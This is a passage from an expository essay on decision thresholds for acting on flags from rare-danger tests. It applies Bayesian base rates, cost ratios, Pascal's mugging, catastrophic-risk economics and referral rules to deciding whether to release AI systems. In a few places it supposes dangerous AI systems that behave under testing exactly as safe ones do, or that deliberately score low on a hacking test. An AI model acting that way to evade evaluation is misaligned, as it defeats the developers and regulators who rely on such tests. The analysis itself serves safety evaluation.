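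Whether a predictor produces too many false positives depends on how people respond to its results. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients. Report of a prospective study* followed 4,800 patients admitted to a Veterans Administration hospital. Many measures correlated with later suicide, but every attempt to identify particular patients missed many cases and produced "far too many false positive cases to be workable". The missed cases are a defect whatever the response. But a list with too many false positives to justify confining patients might still be good enough for deciding whom to telephone.

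The response also has to do some good. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* states that even a test that changes a patient's treatment should not have been done if the patient will not benefit. Likewise, if holding back a dangerous AI system would prevent little of the harm, L is small even if the harm is severe.

A high share of correct flags does not always justify action either. Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, pointed out that background data can identify groups in which 50% to 80% of people will soon commit crimes, and that society leaves these people free. If this is a judgement about costs, refusing to act on an 80% probability implies that a miss is less than a quarter as bad as a false alarm. Livermore and colleagues instead attribute the refusal to people's reluctance to imprison anyone who is not guilty of something. The expected-cost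 rule can account for that reluctance only by counting the injustice as part of the cost of a false alarm.

### Why the false-alarm rate usually matters more

When danger is rare, a developer who wants more trustworthy flags should usually focus on lowering the false-alarm rate. The odds that a flag is correct are O·H/F. Raising the hit rate H from 90% to its maximum of 100% improves those odds by only a ninth, while lowering the false-alarm rate F can improve them without limit. In the running example, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct flags from 1.8% to just under 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%.

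The comparison is less one-sided once errors are weighted by cost. Per million systems, lowering F by one percentage point spares 9,990 safe systems from false alarms, while raising H by one point catches 10 more dangerous ones. Lowering F is therefore worth more unless L exceeds 999. With L = 100, eliminating every miss is worth about as much as cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4%.

A better hit rate mainly makes a pass more reassuring. If the test caught 99% of dangerous systems, only about 1 in 95,000 of those that passed would be dangerous, instead of 1 in 9,500. This matters most to a regulator whose L is above 9,490, who currently cannot release a system just because it passed.

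Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, dispute that rare events must produce many false alarms. They argue that the problem is limited to predictors that use a single index, and present a rule combining three variables that identifies 70% of true cases and flags nobody else, at a base rate of 100 per 100,000. The example is consistent with the formula, since every flag is correct if F is zero. But confirming such a rule takes a lot of data. With a hit rate of 70% and this base rate, most flags are correct only if F is below 0.07%. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would have to try the rule on about 4,300 safe cases without a false alarm.

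Uncertainty about a small false-alarm rate can make a flag almost impossible to interpret. *The First Positive* estimates the probability that a baby, Casey, had a medical condition after testing positive for it. The estimate went from 1.7% to 100% as the false-alarm rate varied over ranges the authors considered reasonable. A company would be in much the same position if it got the first flag from a new test of AI systems after trying the test on only a few dozen safe ones.

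### Which population the base rate describes

The base rate has to be the rate among the systems that are tested. Scientific American notes that doctors seldom test people at random, and that a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever belongs to a group in which the disease is far more common than in the general public.

Suppose a developer runs the full test only on systems that fail a quick check, and that 80% of dangerous systems and 4% of safe ones fail it. Out of a million systems, 800 dangerous and 39,960 safe ones go on to the full test. The base rate among them is about 2%, and a system flagged by the full test has a 26% probability of being dangerous. A developer who kept using the original base rate of 1 in 1,000 would underestimate that probability at 1.8%. A developer who started from 2% and then counted the failed check again as evidence would overestimate it at 88%.

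Giving the full test only to systems that fail a quick check can also change the test's error rates. The safe systems in this group may be the ones that most resemble dangerous systems, so the full test may wrongly flag a larger share of them. If its false-alarm rate in this group is 20% instead of 5%, the probability that a flagged system is dangerous is only 8%.

Test collections are another source of wrong base rates. A laboratory that tries the example test on 100 dangerous and 100 safe models will see 90 correct flags and 5 false ones. It could truthfully report that 95% of flags were correct, but that figure depends on half the tested models being dangerous. A related mistake is to read the hit rate as the share of flags that are correct. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues do this, and later experiments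 found people neglecting base rates in other settings.

American courts have made the opposite mistake and treated a low share of correct flags as proof that a method does not work. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan wrote that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence over several years, among people in institutions who had already been violent. A dissenting Supreme Court justice cited the figure as evidence that such testimony is wrong two times out of three. Mossman reexamined one of the underlying studies, in which 11% of 435 people were violent within five years. Clinicians predicted that 49 of them would be violent and were correct for 35% of those people. They were also correct for 92% of the 386 they considered safe. This gives a hit rate of about 35%, a false-alarm rate of about 8% and a likelihood ratio of 4.3, which is weak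 evidence but better than chance. If the likelihood ratio stayed the same, about 4% of predictions of violence would be correct in a population where 1% of people are violent, and 81% where half are.

The base rate also depends on how danger is defined. Livermore and colleagues note that a legal test of dangerousness must settle both which acts count as dangerous and how probable they are. A broader definition raises the base rate but usually lowers the average cost of a miss. Suppose that counting minor harms makes 1 AI system in 100 dangerous instead of 1 in 1,000, and that the cost ratio L falls from 100 to 10. The likelihood-ratio threshold stays at about 10. A reviewer who used the broad base rate but kept the cost ratio for serious harm would get a threshold of about 1 and hold back far too many systems.

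Every system belongs to many populations, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. Levi, in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between permitting people to use a base rate as the probability for a particular case and requiring them to. He adds that this question interacts with how precise the base rate is and what is known about the reference class, and that a probability may be indeterminate. For AI, the population of all released systems is large, but most of them are unlike the most capable new model. Its closest predecessors are more relevant, but there are very few of them. If 20 earlier models all proved safe, the base rate could still be 14%, since at that rate 20 models in a row would be safe about 5% of the time. At 14%, a regulator with L = 100 should hold back the next model even if it passes the example test, while at 1% a pass would be enough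 to release it.

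## When a miss costs vastly more than a false alarm

A regulator with a cost ratio L of 100 already holds back many systems that are probably safe. If a miss could kill thousands of people and a false alarm would only delay a product by a few weeks, L might be in the millions. The threshold 1/(L·O) then falls far below 1, and the regulator needs strong evidence of safety before letting a system proceed.

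The following figures continue the normal example, with d′ = 2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| L | Threshold | Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 98% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | −1.30 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | −2.45 | 99.9996% | 99.3% |

At L = 10,000 the test is still useful. It clears 44% of safe systems, which reduces the expected loss by 28% compared with holding everything back. At L = 1,000,000 it clears fewer than 1% of safe systems and reduces the expected loss by only 0.3%.

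Each tenfold increase in L again lowers the cutoff by 1.15 standard deviations, because the likelihood ratio changes exponentially with the score. A reviewer who knows L only to within a factor of ten can still place the cutoff fairly closely, but even that small shift can reduce the share of safe systems the test clears from 44% to 10%.

### How strong the evidence of safety must be

Bell curves extend indefinitely, so in theory some score is always low enough to justify release. But many real tests have a bounded likelihood ratio, which limits how strongly any result can favour safety. In the running example, the best possible result is a pass, which is only 9.5 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. Once L exceeds about 9,490, even a pass can't justify release, so the test can't change the decision.

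Finely graded scores do not remove the limit if some dangerous systems are indistinguishable from safe ones. Suppose 1% of dangerous systems behave under testing exactly as safe systems do. Every result that safe systems produce is then at least 1% as common among dangerous systems as among safe ones, so no result can favour safety by more than 100 to 1. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, no score would justify release if L were above about 100,000. Repeating the test would not help. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines unanimous evidence in archaeology, law and cryptography, and shows that more unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in the conclusion once an analyst allows for a systemic failure.

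At L = 1,000,000, the running example needs evidence that favours safety by about 1,000 to 1. Three passes give 857 to 1 and four give about 8,100 to 1, so four are enough if the passes are independent and the same trick would not get a dangerous system through all of them. Each further tenfold increase in L requires roughly one more pass. But 19% of safe systems would fail at least one of the four tests.

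*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model of a specialised system that can do a task itself or pass it on for a fee. The system can handle most tasks, but a few would be disastrous for it to attempt, and a detector has to recognise them. For the system to do better than passing on every task, the detector's miss rate must fall in proportion to 1/L as the loss L from attempting a disastrous task grows. The cost of running the detector need only grow as log L, because each additional independent observation divides the miss rate by a roughly constant factor. A loss 1,000 times as large therefore requires one-thousandth of the miss rate, but adds only a fixed amount to the running cost.

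Training the detector is harder. Qian calculates that the number of labelled disasters needed to learn and certify such a low miss rate grows at least in proportion to the loss. A well-run system produces few disasters to learn from, so its developers must rely on history, simulations or other people's failures.

The detector also needs information that the specialist lacks. If disastrous and safe tasks look identical in the information the detector receives, it lets through the same share of both. Its results then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and above a critical loss the specialist should pass on everything. Expressed as a cost ratio, Qian's critical loss is the point where L·O = 1, as the general rule implies. If the loss grows without limit, a result remains useful only if a disastrous task could never produce it. Qian's alternative is to cap the loss, for example with a spending limit,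 so that a fixed miss rate remains tolerable.

### Losses without a limit

If L can grow without limit, the threshold falls towards zero for any base rate above zero. Any test result, even a pass, would then justify holding a system back, so anyone could block any project by describing a large enough disaster.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), named after a term in a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the objection with a dialogue. A mugger without a gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming he can use magic powers to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will keep any such promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is almost 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. In the terms of the rule, L is about 10¹⁸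 and the action probability is about 10⁻¹⁸, a hundred times lower than the probability Pascal stated. Every number is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity don't explain the result.

One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. Pascal reasons this way early in the dialogue, when he allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of receiving 100 livres but thinks 20,000 much less likely. He later makes the mistake of accepting a single probability for any promise, however large. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty", which makes a claim less probable the more people it would put in one person's power. If the prior odds fall at least as fast as L rises, L·O stops growing and the threshold stays above zero. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also lead people to dismiss huge dangers that are probable enough to take seriously. *Planning for Pascal's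 Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility.

Whether concern about human extinction is a Pascal's mugging depends largely on the probabilities. *Pascal's mugging*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares work on such risks to voting, where people accept a small chance of affecting a large outcome. But some of the difficulty remains even when the claims are more believable. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic powers with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it.

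Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived a related problem from ordinary statistics. In his model, economic growth follows a bell curve, but an analyst must estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size. But the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the severity of an economic collapse. No matter how many observations the analyst has, this value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Society should then apparently sacrifice almost anything to secure a little more future consumption.

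Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Its exact form sets a floor on consumption and shows that the expected value grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilization. On one set of assumptions, valuing civilization at 100 times current consumption per person puts the floor at 1% of current consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts it at 0.1%. Any floor above zero makes the expected value finite, but the result then depends heavily on where the floor is, which nobody knows.

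Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, rejects the assumption that losses have no limit, because that assumption would commit society to spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which gives the loss L a maximum.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. Weitzman gave a fat tail to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption itself has the fat tail, the expected value is infinite only when people's risk aversion, on a standard scale, is greater than one plus the tail's exponent, which is smaller for fatter tails. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates were about 4.2 for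 all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the fatter tail, risk aversion would have to exceed 3.4, and Weitzman's examples use 2. But national slumps, from which countries can recover with outside help, are weak evidence about a disaster that strikes the whole world at once.

Nordhaus also points out that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts should not affect the choice of policy, however bad they are. Similarly, a regulator who expects other developers to release equally dangerous systems anyway cannot count the whole catastrophe as the cost of a miss.

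These replies make L finite but don't determine its size. Two reviewers whose estimates of the worst loss differ by a factor of 1,000 will still have thresholds that differ by the same factor. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to apply cost–benefit analysis. Both economists mention AI only in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement".

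### When the calculated danger is tiny

A developer with a very large L might still release a system if a careful analysis put the probability of catastrophe low enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such an estimate is rarely as low as it looks, because it holds only if the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

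P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw. With L = 1,000,000, the action probability is just under one in a million, so the report's figure would justify release but the corrected one would not.

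A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts also make errors when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left an important reaction out of their model.

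Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. A 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

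Some physicists have given far lower figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper on such experiments, reports that Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, the chance that it is wrong matters far more than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument tends to raise an estimate of danger that is already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher, though in principle doubt could also lower it. They apply the same doubt to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

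The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Finding a flaw in a safety argument returns the reader to whatever probability seemed right without the argument, since the flaw is not in itself evidence of danger. A safety argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being worthless can therefore reduce that probability by a factor of at most 1,000. If the base rate of dangerous systems is 1 in 1,000 and L is 1,000,000, a developer relying on such an argument alone would need to be at least 99.9% sure that it was sound.

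Independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt, because a catastrophe would require all of them to fail. One study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them harmless. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays showed that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

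Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel. Pascal could give the mugger a similar reply, since a being with magic powers might equally reward people who keep their wallets. The reply fails when there is a specific reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other.

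### When a false alarm is also a disaster

L is a ratio, so extreme stakes do not always make it large. If a false alarm also does enormous harm, the large losses can cancel. For instance, a false warning of nuclear attack could start a war. Weitzman raised the same difficulty about climate policy, asking how to compare the fat tail of global warming with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

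Suppose that holding back one AI system leads people to use another. Let M be the harm a dangerous system does, D the cost of delay, and q the probability that the replacement does the same harm M. Holding the first system back costs D + q·M whether or not it is dangerous, so

L = (M − D − q·M) / (D + q·M)

If D = 1, M = 1,000,000 and the replacement is certain to be harmless, L is about 1,000,000. If the replacement has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, L drops to about 998, and the running example needs one pass instead of four to justify release. As M grows further, the action probability approaches q, the replacement's chance of being dangerous. At very high stakes, then, the developer should hold a system back only if it is more likely to be dangerous than its replacement.

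A false alarm can also be disastrous because of the benefits it delays or prevents. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left without AI far more capable than people. Bostrom assumes that with such AI, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97%. Each person loses 40 years in a miss and 1,360 in a false alarm, so L is only about 0.03, even though a miss means human extinction. If success added only 20 years of life, L would be 2 and the break-even probability 33%.

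*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which concerns AI with broad human-level abilities, reaches a less extreme conclusion. It finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

Bostrom acknowledges that his calculation leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the resulting policy reckless. Including future people could change L greatly. Suppose that extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives of 80 years each, and that never building superintelligence would leave those lives unaffected. That adds about 10 million life-years per person alive today to the cost of a miss. L rises to about 7,400, and the break-even probability falls from 97% to about 0.01%.

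Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of death in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. The expected-cost rule can account for consent only by adding a cost for launching without it.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on how long the delay lasts. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population in a year. Suppose a one-year pause would make a dangerous superintelligence safe. On Bostrom's assumptions, an unnecessary pause takes an average of about 11 years of life from each person, while failing to pause when it was needed takes almost 1,400. L is then about 130 instead of 0.03, and the pause is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 0.8%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often best to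 pause for months or a few years once such a system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and make rapid progress on safety. But Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

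## Adding a third choice: test further or refer the case

A developer can pause a launch to study a system further instead of releasing or abandoning it. Without this third choice, a decision-maker near the threshold must pick one of the other two even when more evidence would be easy to get. Doctors have worked out when to order another test, and engineers have separately worked out when a machine should refer a case to someone else.

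### When to run another test

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. If B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and C the cost of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above C/(B + C), the treatment threshold. Since B/C is the cost ratio L, this threshold equals the action probability 1/(1 + L). UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter, applies it to influenza. A drug costs $60 and shortens the illness by a day, which the chapter values at $160. C is therefore $60 and B, the net benefit of treating a patient who has influenza, is $100, so the doctor should treat if the probability of influenza is above 60/160, or 37.5%.

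In *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) argue that doctors have seldom used the method because it requires them to quantify every cost. They suggest starting from the probability instead. A woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics are justified only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. A doctor may be able to judge whether it is without knowing either cost.

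Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only when the probability falls between them.

For an AI system, "restrict" takes the place of "treat". Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss L and the test T, which includes any delay it causes. As before, H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. If the system is dangerous with probability p, the expected costs are:

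- release without testing: p·L
- restrict without testing: 1 − p
- test and follow the result: p·(1 − H)·L + (1 − p)·F + T

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds each threshold by setting two of these costs equal. Releasing and testing cost the same when p·H·L = (1 − p)·F + T, which gives

testing threshold = (F + T) / (H·L + F)

Restricting and testing cost the same when (1 − p)·(1 − F) − T = p·(1 − H)·L, which gives

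test-treatment threshold = (1 − F − T) / [(1 − F) + (1 − H)·L]

In the running example, H is 90% and F is 5%. With L = 100, the thresholds are:

| Cost of the test, T | Release below | Restrict above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056% | 8.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.078% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.61% | 4.1% |
| 0.84 | 0.99% | 1.0% |

The first row shows the range of base rates found earlier, about 1 in 1,800 to 8.7%, which assumed a free test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two thresholds as the original threshold split in two by the test's likelihood ratios. For a free test, the lower threshold is the original threshold odds, 1/L, divided by the likelihood ratio of a flag, and the upper threshold is 1/L divided by the likelihood ratio of a pass.

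*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, gives an example of a probability above the range where testing is useful. A man whose chest pain is typical of heart disease has a 90% probability of having it. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it only to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so for them the test can't change the decision.

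Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions of the 1975 model in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. The model assumes that the patient has one illness or none, that there is an effective treatment, and that the costs and benefits are finite. The first assumption is doubtful for AI, because a system might both help people make weapons and hack computers, and a restriction that deals with one danger may do nothing about the other.

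### What a further test is worth

The value of a test is the expected cost of the better decision without it, minus the expected cost of following its results. In the running example with L = 100, releasing a typical system untested has an expected cost of 0.1, and following the test has an expected cost of 0.06. The test is therefore worth running on such a system only if it costs less than 0.04. If wrongly restricting a safe system costs $10 million, this limit is about $400,000.

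Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace this way of valuing information to Charles Peirce, who in 1884 valued tornado forecasts by the profit from correct warnings minus the loss from mistaken ones. Peirce considered only tornadoes improbable enough for people to take no precautions without a forecast, so his formula covers only the lower threshold. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most when the probability of danger is exactly at the action probability, where the decision-maker has no preference between the other two choices. In the notation used here, its value at that point is

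(H − F)·L/(1 + L)

If T is higher than this, there is no testing range, so the test is not worth running at any probability of danger. With L = 100, the limit is 0.84, which is why the two thresholds in the last row of the table almost meet at 1%. A free test always has a testing range unless H equals F, in which case its results are uninformative. For the influenza patient, a test with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is never worth more than $26.25.

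The value of a test depends heavily on the starting probability, so the result of one test can determine whether another is worthwhile. Suppose the developer can repeat the example test and the second run is independent of the first. A flag raises the probability of danger to 1.8%, close to the action probability of 1%, so a second test is worth 0.76, 19 times as much as the first. A pass lowers the probability to about 0.01%, below the testing range, so a second test is worth nothing.

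Repeating the test on flagged systems would cut the total cost for a million systems from about 60,000 to 21,500, excluding test costs. Only about 51,000 systems would need the second run. The option of a second run also makes the first more valuable. A test that costs 0.06 isn't worth running on a typical system if it can be run only once, but it is if the developer can repeat it after a flag. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds apply to the last available test, so using them earlier can lead a developer to stop too soon.

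Böttcher and Felder compare restricting only when every test is positive with restricting when any test is positive. Under the first policy, testing stops at the first negative result, and under the second it stops at the first positive one. The order of the tests doesn't affect the final decision but does affect the total cost of testing, so it is usually best to begin with a test that is cheap or likely to end the process early. In their applications to prostate cancer, bowel cancer and heart disease, the best combination of tests depended on both the probability of disease and the cost ratio. They assumed that test results were independent given a patient's state of health, but acknowledged that real results may be correlated.

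### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow studied a related choice in 1957 and 1970. A machine that recognises printed characters can either read a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow assigned a fixed penalty, c, to each rejection and asked when rejecting was worth that penalty.

Suppose that either error has a cost of 1 and a correct decision has a cost of 0. If a system is dangerous with probability p, the expected cost is 1 − p for restricting it and p for releasing it. Chow's rule is to refer the case when the smaller of these exceeds c, the cost of referral. If c is 0.2, the decision-maker releases systems whose probability of being dangerous is below 20%, restricts those above 80% and refers the rest. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, points out that there is no reason to refer any case if c is 0.5 or more, because a random guess has an expected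 cost of 0.5.

Extending the rule to unequal errors requires only a change in the cost of releasing a dangerous system. Let a miss cost L, a false alarm 1 and a referral R. The expected costs are p·L for releasing, 1 − p for restricting and R for referring. Comparing them gives

- release when p < R/L
- restrict when p > 1 − R
- refer in between

With L = 10,000 and R = 0.2, the decision-maker clears a system if its probability of being dangerous is below 0.002%, restricts it above 80% and refers everything else. Without the option to refer, they would clear systems below about 0.01% and restrict the rest. Referral therefore lowers the threshold for clearing a system by a factor of five and raises the threshold for restricting one by a factor of 8,000. The second shift is much larger because most systems above 0.01% are safe, so restricting one has an expected cost of nearly 1, while referring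 it costs 0.2.

In the running example, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and independent tests, the expected costs are:

| Test results | Probability of danger | Release | Restrict | Refer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 0.0011% | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Release |
| One pass | 0.011% | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Refer |
| No test | 0.1% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Refer |
| One flag | 1.8% | 177 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Refer |
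| Two flags | 24% | 2,449 | 0.76 | 0.20 | Refer |
| Three flags | 85% | 8,538 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Restrict |

With these values, the decision-maker should refer a system whether it passes or fails a single run of the test. The referral range disappears if R reaches L/(1 + L). This limit is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, as in Chow's original rule, and almost 1 when L is 10,000.

### How the two schemes differ

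Pauker and Kassirer's scheme and Chow's both compare the expected costs of three choices and use the third in a middle range around the action probability. They differ in how they calculate the cost of the third choice. Pauker and Kassirer model the test's possible results, including its errors, so the expected cost of testing changes with p. Chow uses the same cost for every case.

If the next test or judge is perfect, H is 1 and F is 0. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds then become T/L and 1 − T, the same as Chow's with R = T. But using a fixed loss for referral can give a badly wrong threshold when misses are very harmful. Suppose that referring a case to reviewers adds a loss of 0.2, and that they never restrict a safe system but miss 1% of dangerous ones. With L = 10,000, that 1% miss rate lowers the upper threshold from 80% to 0.8% and hardly changes the lower one.

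Chow's rule is to refer the system with two flags, at a cost of 0.2. But if the reviewers miss 1% of dangerous systems, the expected cost of referral is 24.7, because the 24% chance of danger and the 1% chance of a miss together add 24.5. The expected cost of restricting the system is only 0.76. The same calculation applies if the reviewers are perfect but the system stays in use during the review and does 1% of its total harm in that time. A cost of 0.2 is therefore realistic only if the system stays out of use until the review ends and the reviewers almost never miss a dangerous system.

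Machine-learning researchers have also moved from setting a fixed penalty for referring a case towards modelling how well the next judge performs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes abstaining from "learning to defer", in which the designers usually model the performance of the human expert who takes over. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for two judges when all errors are equally bad. The first judge should refer a case if the second judge's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than the penalty for referral.

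A simpler, common method is to refer the cases in which the first judge is least confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the best rule if the second judge's accuracy is the same on every case. The method can fail if the second judge is a specialist. A biologist may be much better than an automated test at assessing a model's knowledge of viruses but no better at assessing its hacking skills. A developer who refers the most doubtful cases of both kinds will waste some of the biologist's time on hacking cases.

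### When the probabilities or the referral rule are wrong

Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals if the estimated probabilities are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which can compensate when the estimates are less reliable for one class than for another. Their method gave better results than Chow's rule in classifying images of land taken by several sensors.

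Small errors in the estimated probability of danger matter most at the lower threshold. Suppose a developer puts this probability at 0.001% when it is really 0.01%. With L = 10,000, the developer clears the system, and the expected cost is 1, five times the cost of referral. Calibration (whether the probabilities match observed frequencies) is also hard to check at this level. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.002% of cleared systems are dangerous, the developer would need to clear about 150,000 of them without missing a dangerous one. A developer could do this for users' requests but not for new frontier models.

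Even with plenty of data, a simple classifier's confidence may be a poor guide to which cases to refer. Cortes and colleagues give an example in which the classifier can only place a single cutoff on a line, and the cases worth referring all lie far out on one side. Confidence-based methods refer cases within some margin of the cutoff, so no choice of margin will refer the right ones.

The hacking test discussed earlier has this problem if some dangerous systems deliberately score very low. A classifier with one cutoff would clear the lowest-scoring systems most confidently, although they might need further study more than systems with middling scores. Cortes and colleagues address this by learning two functions together, one to classify cases and another to decide which to refer. In their experiments, this often did notably better than the best existing method based on confidence alone.

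### When the next judge is no better

Referral helps little if the next judge makes the same mistakes, and it does harm if the next judge makes more of them. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes an experiment in which a general image classifier could pass pictures to a specialist in dogs. Over the whole collection, the general model was right 67.6% of the time and the specialist 34.1%. When the general model passed on the quarter of pictures it was least confident about, their combined accuracy fell to 63.7%. With a rule that estimated which model was more likely to be right, it fell only to 66.1%. When the general model had to pass on three-quarters of the pictures, choosing them by confidence was worse than choosing them at random.

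Referring uncertain cases to a better second judge can help a lot. In *System Switch* (2026), a small, fast model answered 600 questions about which command to give and was right 56% of the time. A slower model that reasoned before answering was right 69% of the time. When the fast model referred the 30% of questions it was least confident about to the slow model, the combination was right 75% of the time. But the researchers chose the fast model and the referral rate using the same 600 questions, which probably exaggerates the gain. When they made those choices on separate data, the combination did 8 percentage points better than random referral but 5 points worse than the slow model alone, though the 5-point gap was within the margin of error.

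The gain over random referral also depended on how well a fast model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The gain was 15 points for the model whose confidence did this best and zero for the two whose confidence did it worst. When the researchers paired another trained model with a weaker one, referral never improved on the stronger model's own accuracy.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies referral to the decision of whether to offer a donated kidney out of order, where one kind of error is worse than the other. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Organ procurement organizations normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority, and it can deteriorate while they search for a suitable match. Offering it out of order may save it,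 but is unfair to patients higher on the list.

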